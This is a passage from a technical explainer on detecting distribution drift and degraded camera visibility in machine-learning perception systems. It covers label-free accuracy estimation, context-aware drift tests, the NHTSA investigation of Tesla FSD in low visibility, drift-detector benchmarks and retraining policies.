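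### Estimating accuracy under an assumption

If P(Y|X) is constant, testers can reweight the errors on old labelled cases:

estimated new error = average over old cases of [ P_new(x) / P_old(x) × error ].

Under the first explanation for the icy road, each shiny road gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and each dull one a weight of 0.64/0.40 = 1.6, which gives an error of 17%. The method also requires the old data to include every kind of input that occurs in the new data. If the old images contain no fog, reweighting them cannot make them represent foggy conditions.

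A simpler estimate is the model's average confidence. If a classifier's highest score for each input averages 0.85, its estimated accuracy is 85%. This assumes that the scores remain calibrated in the new conditions. The assumption failed for Faster R-CNN in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, where the calibration error was already large in clear weather and rose in rain.

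Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which can work even with poorly calibrated scores. Testers first choose a threshold t on old labelled data so that

share of old cases with a score below t = error rate on old cases.

They then estimate

new error rate = share of new cases with a score below t.

For example, if a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 clear images, t is set so that exactly 100 of the images score below it, perhaps at 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 rainy images score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18%. This assumes that the same threshold still gives the right error rate in rain. In tests on both artificially altered images and naturally different datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues point out that the method must fail for some kinds of drift.

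Disagreement between models gives another estimate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a pattern across many neural networks. If one plots each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data, the points often lie close to a line. The share of cases on which two models agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Ignoring a rescaling of the percentages, the estimate is

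new accuracy = a × old accuracy + b,

where a and b come from the agreement of many pairs of models. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of clear images and 80% of rainy ones, and another pair on 80% and 65%. The line through these points has a = 1.5 and b = −55, so a model with 88% accuracy in clear weather should have about 77% in rain. Testers can check whether the agreement points lie on a line at all, but they need labels to confirm that accuracy follows the same one. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. It would break down if fog led all the models to make the same mistake, because they would still agree.

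*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a 2023 method that trains extra classifiers to match the deployed model on the training data but contradict it on the new data. Contradicting the model is difficult when the new data resemble what it has learned. If it is easy, the training data give little support to the model's answers on the new data, which suggests harmful drift. Detectron assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, so it wouldn't detect the new speed limit.

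### Estimating the accuracy of an object detector

Object detectors are harder to assess because missed objects have no scores. In the invented foggy street example from the section on measuring performance, an estimate based on average confidence would stay at 90% while the number of missed cars rose from 28 to 73.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use boxes that an object detector normally discards. Many models first draw several overlapping boxes around each object and then keep only the one with the highest score. The method calculates two numbers for each image. Consistency, C, is high if low-scoring final boxes closely match the discarded boxes around them, which tends to happen when the model repeatedly mistakes background for an object. Reliability, R, is high if the boxes around a high-scoring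 final box also have high scores. The estimate is

estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × average C + w₂ × average R.

The team fitted the weights on labelled images with artificial changes, including the ImageNet-C filters for snow, frost and fog. It then tested the formula on an unaltered dataset that it had left out of the fitting. The datasets included BDD100K, Cityscapes and a collection of low-light photographs, so the test covered natural differences between datasets but did not compare one kind of weather with another.

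For vehicles, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points across four object detectors and two ways of altering the images, compared with 9.2 for average thresholded confidence. Both figures are for accuracy averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For mAP50, tested on one detector, the typical error was 10.2 points. YOLO11m lost 16.5 points in rain on ACDC, so an estimate of that loss with a 10.2-point error might be about 6 points or about 27.

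Yoo and colleagues assume that the two numbers relate to accuracy in new conditions the same way they did in the altered images. Agnihotri and colleagues found a weak correlation between filtered and real fog, which is a reason to check this assumption before relying on it in fog. An object that never gets a box of any kind also contributes nothing to either number.

A few correct answers can reduce reliance on such assumptions. Zhang and colleagues correct guessed losses with a small number of true ones. They used a much larger network to guess the labels for an image classifier, and they also describe a version in which the deployed model guesses its own labels. They created the drift by gradually adding noise to the images.

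### Comparing rain with earlier rain

Ordinary two-sample tests raise alarms even for expected changes. In the air-base weather records studied in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, the drift measure rose to 0.2 after only 15 days as a new season began. Making the test less sensitive would reduce such alarms, but the test would also miss faults such as a scratched lens.

A better solution is to compare images taken in the same weather. Suppose rain makes up 10% of the old images and 60% of the new ones, and average brightness is 140 in clear weather and 100 in rain. The overall average falls from 136 to 116, which would set off an alarm. If the operator compares only rainy images, the average is 100 in both windows and there is no alarm. If a damaged camera lowers the average for the new rainy images to 90, the comparison can reveal the drop.

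The simplest version selects old images with the same mix of conditions as the new ones and runs an ordinary test. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a more general version for conditions, or contexts, that vary continuously, such as rainfall or time of day. This test sets aside some of the new images, for example a quarter. For the context of each of these images, it calculates an MMD that gives the most weight to images from similar contexts, then averages the results. New images taken in rain of 8 mm/h are therefore compared mainly with old images taken in rain of about 8 mm/h.

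The permutation test needs a change as well. Plain shuffling would spread the rain evenly between the windows, and the real data would look unusual merely because they don't have that even mix. Cobb and Van Looveren instead assign each image to the new window with the probability

e(c) = P(new window | context c).

If the two windows in the example above are the same size, this probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86% for a rainy image and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 31% for a clear one. The shuffled windows then have roughly the same shares of rain as the real ones.

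The method has two requirements. First, every context in the new data must also occur in the old data. When a fleet encounters snow for the first time, there is no earlier snow data to compare against, so the system can only report that the condition is new. Second, the recorded context must cover every change that the operator wants to ignore. If the earlier rain fell mostly by day and the new rain falls mostly at night, a comparison that accounts only for rain will raise an alarm because of the darkness.

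In simulations with one number per case, ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms after even a slight narrowing of the contexts, while the context-aware test kept its intended rate. Selecting matching old cases also worked well in the simulations, but it failed on photographs with a more complicated context, the model's predicted probabilities for six groups of objects. The context-aware test still kept its false alarm rate under control on the photographs. The researchers injected the drift by changing which kinds of object made up a group. Neither experiment used images of real weather.

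For vehicles, the context should come from a source other than the camera, such as a rain gauge, the wipers or a weather service. Otherwise, a greasy lens could make images taken in clear weather look foggy, and the system would compare them with earlier images of fog and detect no problem.

Matching also leaves less data to compare. If a fleet stores 10,000 images a month and 3% show heavy rain at night, only 300 remain. Two windows of 300 images must differ by 0.11 for the difference to be significant, compared with 0.019 for two windows of 10,000. The rarest conditions, in which a camera is most likely to fail, therefore need several months or winters of data.

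By design, a matched comparison ignores changes in how often each condition occurs. If fog becomes ten times as common, the foggy images may look the same as before while the total number of missed pedestrians rises sharply. The operator has to track each condition's share separately and multiply it by that condition's miss rate in labelled tests. The comparison also won't detect that a model has always performed badly in rain, because the new rain images look just like the old ones.

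## Recognising poor visibility while the system is running

Comparing this month's images with last month's can show that a fleet is driving through more fog, but it doesn't help a car that is entering a fog bank. The car has a few seconds to detect that its camera no longer sees far enough and then slow down or warn the driver.

### How much time a vehicle has

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it recognises the obstacle from further away than its stopping distance. As in the stop-sign test, the stopping distance is the reaction distance, v × r, plus the braking distance, v² / (2b), where v is the speed, r the reaction time and b the deceleration.

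If the car can see 60 m ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop before hitting an obstacle only below about 20 m/s (73 km/h). At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would travel 45 m before the brakes took effect and hit the obstacle at 26 m/s. The table gives the highest safe speed for other cases.

| Obstacle recognised at | Dry road, 1.5 s to react | Wet road (4 m/s²), 1.5 s | Dry road, 3 s |
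|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 45 km/h | 38 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 60 m | 73 km/h | 60 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 100 m | 102 km/h | 82 km/h | 79 km/h |

These distances are shorter than the visibility in a weather report, which is the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. If an object detector needs 20% of the contrast, then in fog with a visibility of 60 m it detects a car only within about 32 m, and the safe speed drops to 47 km/h.

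The car also needs time to slow down before an obstacle comes into view. Suppose it enters fog at 30 m/s, can recognise obstacles from 60 m away, and a broken-down lorry is 150 m into the fog. The car has 90 m to slow to 20 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 50 m, which leaves the system 40 m, or 1.3 seconds, to recognise the fog and start braking.

Drift statistics are too slow to warn a moving car of poor visibility. At 30 frames per second, a window of 1,000 images takes 33 seconds to fill, and in that time a car at 110 km/h travels about a kilometre. Drift is also the wrong thing to measure, because on a coast with fog every morning, fog isn't a change in the data but is just as dangerous.

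### Signals from a single image

Fog reduces contrast with distance, so a program can estimate visibility by comparing similar objects at different distances. Suppose a lane marking 20 m away is 60 brightness steps lighter than the road, and one 40 m away is 33 steps lighter. The fog formula gives a density β of ln(60/33)/20 = 0.03 per metre, and a visibility of about 100 m. The estimate assumes that both markings have equally fresh paint. If wear has removed a fifth of the nearer marking's contrast, the program calculates a visibility of about 160 m and the car drives too fast. The contrast of the whole image is even less reliable, because a snow-covered field has low contrast in clear air.

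Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past, so a program can look for patches that barely change over several seconds of driving. This check fails when the car is standing still. It can also miss a thin film of water that blurs the entire image without creating a fixed patch. For glare, a program can count the pixels at maximum brightness. But a low sun might saturate only 2% of the image and still hide everyone on the road ahead, so the program should focus on the part of the image that shows the car's path.

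Weather classifiers label each image with a condition such as "fog" or "rain", but don't measure how far the camera can see. When a condition is rare, many of their warnings are wrong. For example, if 1% of images show dense fog, and a classifier recognises 95% of them but also labels 3% of all other images as fog, only 24% of its fog labels are correct. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the camera-based methods could not reliably identify fog.

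Another type of score measures how much an image differs from the training data. A sunny street in a new city may score higher than a foggy street in a city in the training data. Once developers add foggy images to the training data, dense fog scores lower, even though it still hides the cars.

Measured results for single images are also weak. Almansour and Tonguz's best method reached 77% on aerial photographs. Averaging scores over consecutive video frames may help little, because the frames are nearly identical. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, 16 frames contain about as much information as 1.1 independent images. Assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width, averaging those frames would raise the 77% only to 78%, compared with more than 99% for 16 independent images.

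### Signals from several models, frames or sensors

Disagreement between object detectors can indicate that an image is difficult, but the detectors may all fail together, as they did for a partly hidden stop sign in the study by Vassilev and colleagues. If three detectors each miss 30% of pedestrians in fog and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian 2.7% of the time. If they miss the same pedestrians because the fog hides them completely, that figure rises to 30%, and the detectors never disagree.

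A system can also check whether objects vanish between frames. A car that was 50 m ahead a moment ago should still be there unless it turned off or something moved in front of it. It is hard to decide how long to wait before giving a warning. Suppose an object detector processes 10 images per second and misses a distant car in 30% of them, independently each time. A warning after five misses in a row would come about once a minute even if visibility hadn't changed. Waiting for ten misses would reduce this to once every seven hours, but it would add half a second to the response. In practice, misses tend to come in runs, so needless warnings would be more frequent. The method also can't respond to an object that the system never found.

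Comparing sensors gives more independent evidence. Radar uses radio waves, which fog affects much less than light. If radar reports a vehicle 90 m ahead and the camera shows nothing, the camera may be degraded, but the radar may also have picked up an echo from a metal bridge. On an empty road, there is no vehicle for either sensor to detect, so the two agree however dense the fog is.

A large difference between lidar and camera detections could also be a useful warning of poor visibility, since the lidar model in S2R-Bench did much better in real fog than the camera model. But the lidar model's score was still low, so both may miss the same car.

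Since each signal misses some causes, developers may want to use several. A system that warns whenever any signal crosses its limit catches more bad conditions but also gives more needless warnings. Five signals that each give one needless warning per 50 hours would together give about one every 10 hours.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras to see the road, and the driver must supervise it at all times. Its degradation detection system is software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether this software works properly.

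NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its new document of the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, nine crashes and six more recent incidents that may be related. The vehicle estimate counts vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have malfunctioned.

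The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD software fails to detect when reduced visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not concluded that the defect exists. In the crashes it reviewed, it found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or gave an alert too late for the driver to react. NHTSA found that in each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A check for vanishing objects could have helped only in the crashes where FSD had lost track of the vehicle.

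Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Tesla claimed the update would have prevented the three crashes, which goes further than NHTSA's wording. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

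The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

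That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, for example with wipers, headlights or a change in camera exposure. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to changes in the software. The title alone is not evidence of the document's conclusions.

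Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the crash details and the software changes. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way, and its timeline listed no recall or other outcome. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an engineering analysis can end with no defect found, or lead to a recall or other required action. Land Line also reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's case page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, so outsiders can check little of the evidence.

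### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that vision had become so good that radar was lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

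Whether radar adds more noise than information depends on how a system combines the sensors. Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to a car has a typical error of 2 m, the radar's has a typical error of 10 m, and the errors are independent. A plain average of the two estimates has a typical error of 5.1 m, which is much worse than using the camera alone. If the system instead weights each estimate by 1/error², the typical error is 1.96 m, which is slightly better. Musk's argument could therefore be true of a particular design, but it isn't a general reason to leave out radar.

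The right weights also change with the weather. If fog increases the camera's error to 20 m, correct weighting gives a combined error of 8.9 m. A system that keeps its clear-weather weights has an error of 19 m, almost as large as the camera's alone. A car with several sensors therefore still has to recognise when one of them is degraded.

People can't see through dense fog either, but a careful driver slows down. A camera-only car can do the same if it recognises how far it can see, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars do. According to NHTSA, Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has since written to Tesla to request the tests behind this feature and to ask whether Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate. Musk himself has written that small animals on dark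 roads are hard for the cameras to identify, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

Tesla also cites its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures are weak evidence of safety in fog. If 1% of miles were in poor visibility and the crash rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only 9%. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, so the two groups of miles may differ in difficulty.

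The main argument for using several sensors, as Waymo does with cameras, radar and lidar, is that they have different weaknesses. Jalopnik criticises Tesla on the same grounds, asking why a carmaker wouldn't use technology that perceives the surroundings better than people can. Its claim that poor visibility has little effect on lidar is too strong, given how low the lidar model scored in real fog. The case for radar in fog is stronger, but radar can't read signs or lane markings, so a car that loses the use of its cameras may still detect the vehicle ahead but not where the lane goes.

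The alleged defect is narrower than the removal of radar, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) treats as the decision behind the whole case. A car could meet the requirement without radar by warning drivers in time, and having radar would not guarantee compliance.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is usually the best first response. It needs no action from the driver, leaves more time for every later step, and does little harm if the warning was wrong. A system can therefore slow gently on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before doing anything more drastic. Hard braking is riskier because vehicles behind may not see the car in time.

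Handing over to the driver takes time and doesn't improve visibility. At 30 m/s, a car travels 90 m in the three seconds a driver might need to look up and react, which is further than anyone can see in dense fog. The car should therefore start slowing before or during the handover.

The driver must also be paying attention. Digital Trends reports that people become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving well. It adds that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. These exceptions matter because darkness and a low sun also make it harder for the forward cameras to see. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities or that they had to intervene.

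A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it must be able to stop by itself. Stopping in the lane is dangerous because a driver who arrives at 108 km/h and can see only 60 m ahead will hit the stationary car at about 95 km/h. Leaving the road at an exit or pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car must start doing so while its sensors can still find a suitable place.

In patchy fog, a car needs separate limits for entering and leaving the fallback. If it slowed whenever it could see less than 100 m and sped up again above 100 m, small errors in the visibility estimate would make it switch back and forth. It could instead speed up only after it had been able to see at least 150 m for ten seconds.

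### Testing for missed and needless alerts

Testers should score the system on whole encounters with poor visibility rather than on single images. Suppose a car takes 40 seconds to cross a fog bank and the system recognises the fog in every image except those from the first two seconds. It is right for 95% of the images, but at 30 m/s the car travels 60 m into the fog before the system recognises it. An alert that comes too late to act on should therefore count as missed.

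The stopping distance and the fallback determine how quickly the system must recognise poor visibility. Testers can measure each step separately to find out where time is lost. NHTSA asks Tesla for the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, then for the times until the system decides what to do, alerts the driver and disengages.

The invented results below are for a system that warns when it estimates that its visibility is below a set distance. Testers drove it into dense fog 200 times and also recorded its alerts in good visibility.

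| Warns below | Alert in time | Alert too late | No alert | Needless alerts per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 130 | 40 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 90 m | 170 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 130 m | 190 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

With a limit of 90 m, the system misses 5% of fog encounters if late alerts count as successes, and 15% if they count as missed. Raising the limit to 130 m lowers the 15% to 5% but causes many more needless alerts. At 130 m, a driver who meets dense fog once in 100 hours gets 20 needless alerts for every real encounter, and may learn to ignore the alerts. The same limit might be acceptable if it triggered only a slight reduction in speed. Because any change to the limit affects both kinds of error, NHTSA has asked Tesla whether changes that reduced needless braking also caused its system to miss more real hazards.

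Tests for needless alerts should include clear scenes that resemble bad conditions, such as overcast skies, snow-covered fields, tunnels and white lorries. Tests for missed alerts should include fog, dust, glare and dirty lenses at several severities, and vary how suddenly the condition begins. Testers should measure visibility independently, with an instrument or with targets at known distances. If they used the system's own camera to decide when an alert was due, they would miss the same fog that the system misses.

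The number of separate fog encounters limits what a test can prove. A system that warns in time in all 60 of its encounters could still have a true miss rate as high as 6%. Replaying recorded drives with synthetic fog adds cases easily, but it doesn't test whether a person responds. To test that, testers can have drivers who don't expect fog use the system in a driving simulator, and measure how long they take to brake after the alert. Comparing a red alert that chimes with a silent yellow one would show how much the sound and colour together shorten reaction time.

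## Testing drift detectors and deciding when to retrain

A drift detector is harder to test than a visibility warning because testers have to know when the drift began, and recorded data rarely include that date. To test a visibility warning, they can drive a car into fog and time how long the warning takes to appear.

### Why the start of a drift is rarely known

Suppose a fleet's error rate rises over a winter in which snow arrived, salt built up on the lenses and engineers updated the camera software. Nobody can tell afterwards which day the concept changed, and if the drift was gradual, there was no single day. A few real streams have changes at known times. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* provides 11 streams of insect recordings with controlled changes. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) uses Australian electricity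 prices, which have a known change on 2 May 1997. ADWIN, which compares older errors with newer ones, found the right week regardless of which model produced the errors. But results on a single drift are weak evidence of how often a method would find the next one.

Many researchers have therefore tested detectors indirectly, by retraining or resetting the model after each alarm and checking whether its accuracy improves. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, used the same price data to show why this test is unreliable. The task is to predict every half-hour whether the price will rise or fall. The price falls 58% of the time, but rises and falls come in long runs, so predicting the last outcome again is right 85% of the time.

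Suppose a program ignores all the inputs, raises alarms at random moments, and predicts the most common outcome since its last alarm. Without alarms it always predicts a fall and scores 58%. With an alarm after every reading it repeats the last outcome and scores 85%. Between these extremes, more alarms give higher accuracy, although they have nothing to do with drift. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) also found that methods with more alarms usually led to higher accuracy on real streams. The paper draws no strong conclusion from this, partly because the location of the drift was unknown.

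Synthetic streams avoid the problem because a program generates cases by one rule and switches to another at a chosen moment. Testers can then measure every detection delay and count every false alarm. But the rules are often very simple, such as a threshold on the sum of two numbers, so a method that works on them may fail on real data.

### Injecting drift into real data

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, tests 14 methods on seven real datasets with drift added at known points. For each trial, a program shuffles the data, picks a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and alters the cases after it. There were 50 trials for each dataset and kind of drift, with both abrupt and gradual versions.

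An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the drift starts and within a set maximum delay after the drift is complete. The team calculates precision, recall and F1 for alarms instead of boxes. It also reports the delay as a fraction of the maximum delay and the number of false alarms per fixed number of cases.

The table shows the F1 scores of five methods for abrupt drift. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, while the other four monitor the model's errors.

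| Injected drift | What happens after the start | SEED | STEPD | ADWIN | DDM | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | some cases of one class disappear | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Label swap | one class gets another class's label | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Feature permutation | the input columns change places | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Feature filtering | cases with a high value of one input disappear | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

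SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, were the most consistent methods but still far from reliable. Gradual drift was harder for most methods to detect. For gradual label swaps, SEED had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.23, so about three in four of its alarms were false.

A detector can rank first in the benchmark and still perform poorly. GMA had the best average rank for gradual feature filtering, with a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.07. It found the drift because it raised so many alarms, more than nine in ten of which were false.

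ABCD(X) detected feature permutation almost perfectly but missed every label swap, which was unavoidable because a label swap leaves the inputs unchanged. The study explains ABCD(X)'s failure on class prior drift the same way, but this is less convincing because when cases of one class disappear, their inputs disappear too. P(X) therefore usually changes, and a more sensitive test of the inputs might detect this.

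The team chose each method's settings on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. This is sensible because an operator can't tune a drift detector on drift that hasn't happened yet. Most methods improved with tuning. Much of STEPD's strong result came from tuning, while SEED did about as well with its default settings.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Shuffling removes any drift already in the data, but it also removes the seasons. One of the seven datasets is the NOAA weather stream, the daily records from an American air base described in the first section. In their original order, the records cover about 50 winters, and a drift detector that mistook each winter for a lasting change would raise about 50 false alarms. Shuffling mixes January days with July days, so the test no longer penalizes the detector for this mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their method removes this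 temporal structure.

Shuffling the data also removes the similarity between one day and the next. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) argues that the usual definitions of drift need major changes when consecutive data depend on each other. A detector's good results on shuffled data are therefore weak evidence that it will work on video or daily weather.

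The permitted delay is also generous. For NOAA it is 1,500 readings, which would be about four years at one reading a day. A gradual drift takes another 1,500 readings to complete, so an alarm about eight years after the drift starts could still count as correct.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much stable data the test contains. Suppose a method finds every drift with one alarm and raises a false alarm every 5,000 cases. If each drift follows 30,000 stable cases, there are six false alarms for each correct one and the precision is 14%. If each drift follows 5,000 stable cases, the same method has a precision of 50%. To predict how many alarms staff will have to investigate, operators need the false alarm rate and an estimate of how often drift occurs.

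A fleet operator can run a more relevant test on its own recordings, kept in chronological order. It could add a known fault, such as a slight blur, from a random date onwards and repeat this for many dates in every season. Running the drift detector on the original recordings would show how often it raises an alarm without the added fault. Some of those alarms may be due to real drift, so the operator should look for a cause before counting them as false.

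### How the monitored model affects the test

A drift detector that monitors errors depends on the model that makes them. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared three drift detectors on one synthetic stream with gradual drift, using the score

average gap between false alarms / average delay × share of drifts found.

DDM scored 29.6, the best of the three detectors, when monitoring naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class. When monitoring a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, DDM scored the lowest at 1.1 and CUSUM the highest at 40.4.

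The KDD team reports that its ranking of methods was largely the same for five different models. But on the electricity data with label swaps, the Page-Hinkley test had an F1 of 0.00 with one model and 0.78 with another, where it tied for second place. The team's conclusion that the test is ineffective regardless of its settings is therefore too strong.

Iovine and colleagues ran a larger comparison of ten drift detectors on 16 datasets, using one simple type of model and each detector's default settings. No detector was best on all measures. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. If a detector raised more alarms about a drift it had already found, the team counted them as repeated alarms, not false ones. This distinction is useful in practice because five alarms about one scratched lens need only one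 investigation.

Drift is also harder to detect when a model keeps learning after release, because its errors may fall again before the drift detector has collected enough evidence. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* with CUSUM and an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from each new case and replaces outdated trees. With an alarm limit of 25, CUSUM missed 8% of drifts that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. The forest adapted faster to the larger change, so the burst of errors ended sooner.

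Some users may need only good accuracy, but an operator who relies on alarms to learn about a faulty sensor would miss the fault. One remedy is to run a frozen copy of the model in the background and monitor its errors instead. The problem affects the KDD benchmark, because its model trains on every case after predicting it, but not an object detector that stays the same between software releases.

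### The argument that drift detection is ill-posed

Gower-Winter and colleagues (February 2026) question whether drift detection can be tested properly. They start from the weakness described earlier, that the choice of windows determines what seems to have changed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual drift. On real data, researchers usually can't check an alarm against the true date of a drift, so they cite better accuracy as evidence that the detector works.

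Gower-Winter and colleagues call it a fallacy to conclude that a drift detector works because accuracy improves. A working detector may improve accuracy, but so may anything else that makes a model retrain more often. They compared models with and without drift detectors on 11 data streams, including the NOAA rain-prediction stream in its original order.

| Model | How it learns | Accuracy | Kappa |
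|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | always predicts the most common class | 69.8% | 0.0 |
| Naive Bayes | from every reading, without resets | 69.6% | 32.6 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | starts again after each alarm | 71.1% | 35.9 |
| Naive Bayes with a schedule | starts again every 120 readings | 73.2% | 35.7 |
| Random forest, never retrained | from the first 100 readings | 72.8% | 18.9 |
| Random forest, recent data | every 50 readings, from the last 50 | 72.1% | 29.2 |
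| Random forest, all data | every 50 readings, from all so far | 79.1% | 45.6 |

Kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

kappa = 100 × (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A model that always predicts the majority class gets zero.

DDM raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by 1.5 percentage points, but resetting the model every 120 readings, roughly once a season, raised it by 3.6 points without any drift detection. For a Hoeffding tree, adding DDM lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.4%. These results support the argument that better accuracy is poor evidence of successful detection. The schedule and DDM have almost the same kappa for naive Bayes, so the results don't show that the schedule was clearly better.

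Accuracy is also misleading for the random forests. The forest that was never retrained has slightly higher accuracy than the one that used only recent data, but a much lower kappa. It was trained on little more than three months of weather and then used to predict almost 50 years.

The forest that used all the data did best by both measures. This makes sense when weather recurs, because in December the last 50 days are mostly autumn days, while the full record includes every earlier winter. Old data don't always help, though. On the insect stream with abrupt temperature changes, the forest that used only recent data scored 69.8%, while the one that used all the data scored 63.2%.

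The paper is convincing about accuracy but less so about drift detection in general. The question "Has anything changed?" may have no clear answer, but an operator can ask a narrower one, such as whether the miss rate in rain this month is more than 3 percentage points higher than before release. The operator then fixes the periods, the condition and the tolerance in advance, and can use labelled images to check whether an alarm was right. The operator can also confirm some causes directly, for instance by checking the lens for scratches.

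The experiments also cover only one use of an alarm, triggering retraining. Retraining can't restore what a camera loses through a cracked lens or in dense fog, but an alarm can still improve safety in those cases because the operator can take the car off the road. Gower-Winter and colleagues write that drift detection isn't pointless but that its current purpose is misplaced. They want future methods to show where and how the data changed.

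### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Retraining too rarely leaves an outdated model in use, while retraining too often wastes money and adds risk, since every new model can introduce new faults. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the trade-off as a total cost:

total cost = number of retrainings × cost of each + number of errors × cost of each.

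For example, suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions a month, its error rate rises by one percentage point each month after training, and one retraining costs as much as 5,000 errors. If the operator retrains every m months, the extra cost per month, measured in errors, is

5,000 / m + 500 × (m − 1).

This is 5,000 for monthly retraining, about 2,670 for every three months and about 3,330 for every six, so three months is best. If retraining cost ten times as much, the best interval would be ten months. A drift detector doesn't take these costs into account. Regol and colleagues found that retraining after each detected shift works well when retraining is cheap, but leads to far too many retrainings when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the performance of current and future models and allows for uncertainty in the forecast.

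*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed retraining schedule with two kinds of trigger. Each policy could retrain a simple linear model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. The table gives average accuracy on synthetic data after drift, for models that don't learn between retrainings.

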